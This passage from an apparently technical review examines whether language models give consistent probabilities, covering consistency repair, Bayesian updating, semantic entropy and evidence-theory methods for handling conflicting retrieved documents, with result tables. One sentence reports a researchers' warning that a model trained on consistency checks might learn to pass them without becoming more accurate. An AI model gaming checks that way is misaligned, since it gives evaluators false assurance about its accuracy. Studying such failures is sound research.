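Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate. They built a program that asks GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that the trader would choose, and returns the new probability for the original question. They repeated this up to four times, with each round repairing the previous round's forecasts.

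The repaired forecasts did better on the kinds of check the program had used, but they did not reliably improve on other kinds of check or in accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorems, which cover the total score for a whole set of claims. Someone who asks only about E may get a less accurate answer after the repair. If E is false, raising the credence in E from 0.2 to 0.25 worsens the Brier score for E alone from 0.04 to 0.0625.

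Any average gain would also be small. If a forecaster's answers to a question and its negation give two equally accurate estimates of the same probability, averaging them improves the Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap between them. For a gap of 10 percentage points, the improvement is 0.0025, compared with a score of 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 0.5. An experiment with a few hundred questions could easily miss an improvement that small.

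The experiment therefore shows that most of these models' errors come from something other than inconsistency, though it doesn't show that repairing inconsistency is useless. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. They suggest having another program search for checks that the model is likely to fail.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to new evidence. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and considers some evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, it should move to 0.8 after seeing that evidence. The models' stated probabilities differed from the correct update by up to 30 per cent on average. On a betting market, the models often did not bet in the direction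 of their own beliefs.

Pal and colleagues found these problems even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task. So although less consistent models may tend to be less accurate, a highly accurate model can still be inconsistent. Their betting result also shows that fixing a model's stated probabilities may not change what it does.

### Whether a next-word predictor can be consistent

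Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some inconsistency is unavoidable because of how language models generate text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then either picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 after "Is A true?", 0.4 after "Is B true?", and 0.8 after "Is A or B true?" These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But a model that always picks the most probable word will answer "no", "no" and "yes", which is a contradiction. If each question comes in a separate conversation, a model that draws its words according to these probabilities will give the same combination about 29 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8).

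The same thing happens when people ask a model for probabilities. Suppose it is equally likely to put the chance of rain at 0.6 or 0.7, and the chance of no rain at 0.4 or 0.3. If people ask for the two probabilities in separate conversations, the answers will fail to add up to 1 half the time. Goldstein says the underlying problem is that predicting which probability someone would write is different from judging how likely the event is.

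The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities reflect the meaning of the sentences, and that the model is uncertain which number to write. A model that always wrote 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain would avoid the problem. Goldstein also accepts that a model may be able to stay consistent within one conversation, where it can consider its earlier answers.

The user can also often remove the inconsistency by averaging many answers. In the rain example, this gives 0.65 for rain and 0.35 for no rain, which add up to 1. The argument doesn't establish a minimum size for the inconsistency, and the gaps that Potash measured in the best models may be too small to matter for most purposes. The argument is a good reason not to treat a single answer as the model's settled belief, but it gives little reason to expect large errors.

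### Agreement among repeated answers

The randomness that Goldstein describes has a practical use. If a model gives several different answers to the same question, it probably doesn't know the answer. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this idea to detect invented answers with a method called semantic entropy. A program asks the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

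−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer, so differences in wording don't raise the total.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. The entropy is about 1.03 nats, a clear warning that the model may be wrong. The entropy is zero if it answers Canberra every time, but also if it answers Sydney every time, so the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Similarly, the consistency weights don't penalize a student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon, because the student's beliefs are consistent.

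Training a model to give the same answer every time could make it less accurate. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney six times in ten and Canberra the rest, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. If training teaches it always to give its most common answer, the entropy falls to zero and the model is wrong every time. The entropy would also fall to zero if training taught it the right answer, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two outcomes. Similarly, the students' answers were less informative when the students could easily make them consistent.

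*INFOGATHERER* (2026) gives a related warning about MediQ, a system that asks a user follow-up questions until its confidence in its answers is high enough. MediQ's confidence rose steadily during conversations, but agreement among its answers can rise without any new information, because the model generates justifications for its existing answer. With GPT-5 nano, MediQ got only 27.2 per cent of a set of legal questions right.

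Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, tested whether a model could use agreement to decide when to answer and when to say "I don't know". The model received three Wikipedia passages with each question and was supposed to answer if either its memory or the passages contained the answer. With Qwen3 8B, only 35 per cent of the refusals under this method were for questions that the system couldn't have answered, and 41.5 per cent of the answers it gave were correct.

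### Keeping conflict explicit when documents disagree

Shin and colleagues' alternative, also called *ERA*, is one of three systems from 2026 that measure conflict using Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence. Two components estimate whether the passages support an answer, one using the passages and the other using only the question. Each component can leave part of its belief undecided. If one puts 0.7 on "supported" and 0.1 on "unsupported", and the other puts 0.2 and 0.6, the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44. Training emphasizes examples with high conflict, provided that the estimate made using the passages is fairly certain.

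Shin and colleagues score each method from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards both correct answers and appropriate refusals.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.349 | 0.438 |
| DTA, an earlier way of training models to refuse | 0.465 | 0.524 |
| ERA | 0.545 | 0.604 |

ERA beat the best alternative by 0.08 with both models, and it did worse without the component that receives only the question. But ERA measures conflict between two estimates of whether the passages support an answer, and the model makes one of those estimates without the passages. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the passages gave a different answer from the one the model learned in training.

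*INFOGATHERER* describes a system that questions a user about a legal or medical problem and consults reference documents. The system can, for example, assign belief to "flu or COVID" without dividing it between the two. When documents conflict, it moves the conflicting belief to "any of the possibilities". The researchers compared it with an otherwise identical version that turns every document into ordinary probabilities.

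| Model and subject | Ordinary probabilities | With undecided belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, law | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, medicine | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 64.2% | 68.1% |

All four differences favour undecided belief, but some are small. For GPT-5 nano, the 5.2-point difference in law amounts to 11 of 211 questions. The choice of documents could matter as much. When GPT-5 nano wrote its own reference document instead of using medical textbooks, its success rate in medicine rose from 69.3 to 74.6 per cent.

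The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of recording conflict. When a document gave no usable probability, the version with ordinary probabilities had to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, while the other could leave its belief undecided. Unlike Belnap's four values, the system can't later distinguish conflicting documents from uninformative ones, because it stores conflict as undecided belief.

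*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) provides the most direct test because it changes only how the system combines conflicting passages. A small language model estimates how strongly each of five passages supports each possible answer. The system combines these estimates and moves a chosen share of the conflict to "undecided". It answers directly if the undecided part is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher.

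Suppose one passage supports 1912 as the date of an event with a weight of 0.8, another supports 1915 with the same weight, and each leaves 0.2 undecided. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule discards this conflict, which leaves only 0.11 undecided, so the system would give one of the two dates without mentioning the disagreement. Moving 60 per cent of the conflict to "undecided" raises the undecided part to 0.42, so the system would report both dates.

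Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions with unreliable or conflicting passages. The table gives the share of responses with at least one unsupported or false claim, and the share of responses to conflicting passages that described the disagreement without taking sides.

| Treatment of conflict | False or unsupported claims | Disagreement described |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective RAG, the best earlier system | 45.3% | 35.2% |
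| Dempster's rule, which discards conflict | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| 30% of conflict moved to "undecided" | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| 60% moved | 34.8% | 51.2% |
| All moved | 35.2% | 49.8% |

When it used Dempster's rule, the system was no better than Corrective RAG, so its advantage seems to come from keeping the conflict. Hossain and colleagues call the last column "conflict resolution", but they count a response as a success if it reports the disagreement, even though the user still has to settle it.

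The system also declined to answer more often than Corrective RAG (39.2 per cent of cases compared with 25.1 per cent), which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. If refusals contain no false claims, about 57 per cent of its remaining responses had one, compared with 60 per cent for Corrective RAG. But when Hossain and colleagues raised the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, the system declined only 28.4 per cent of the time and made false or unsupported claims in 32.1 per cent of responses. Refusals alone can't explain that result. The lower thresholds led to both more refusals and more false claims, which is strange enough to justify repeating the experiment.

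On the standard questions from the same benchmark, recording conflict made no noticeable difference to how often the system was right. It gave the exact answer 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Corrective RAG. But it was less likely to state something false when its sources disagreed.
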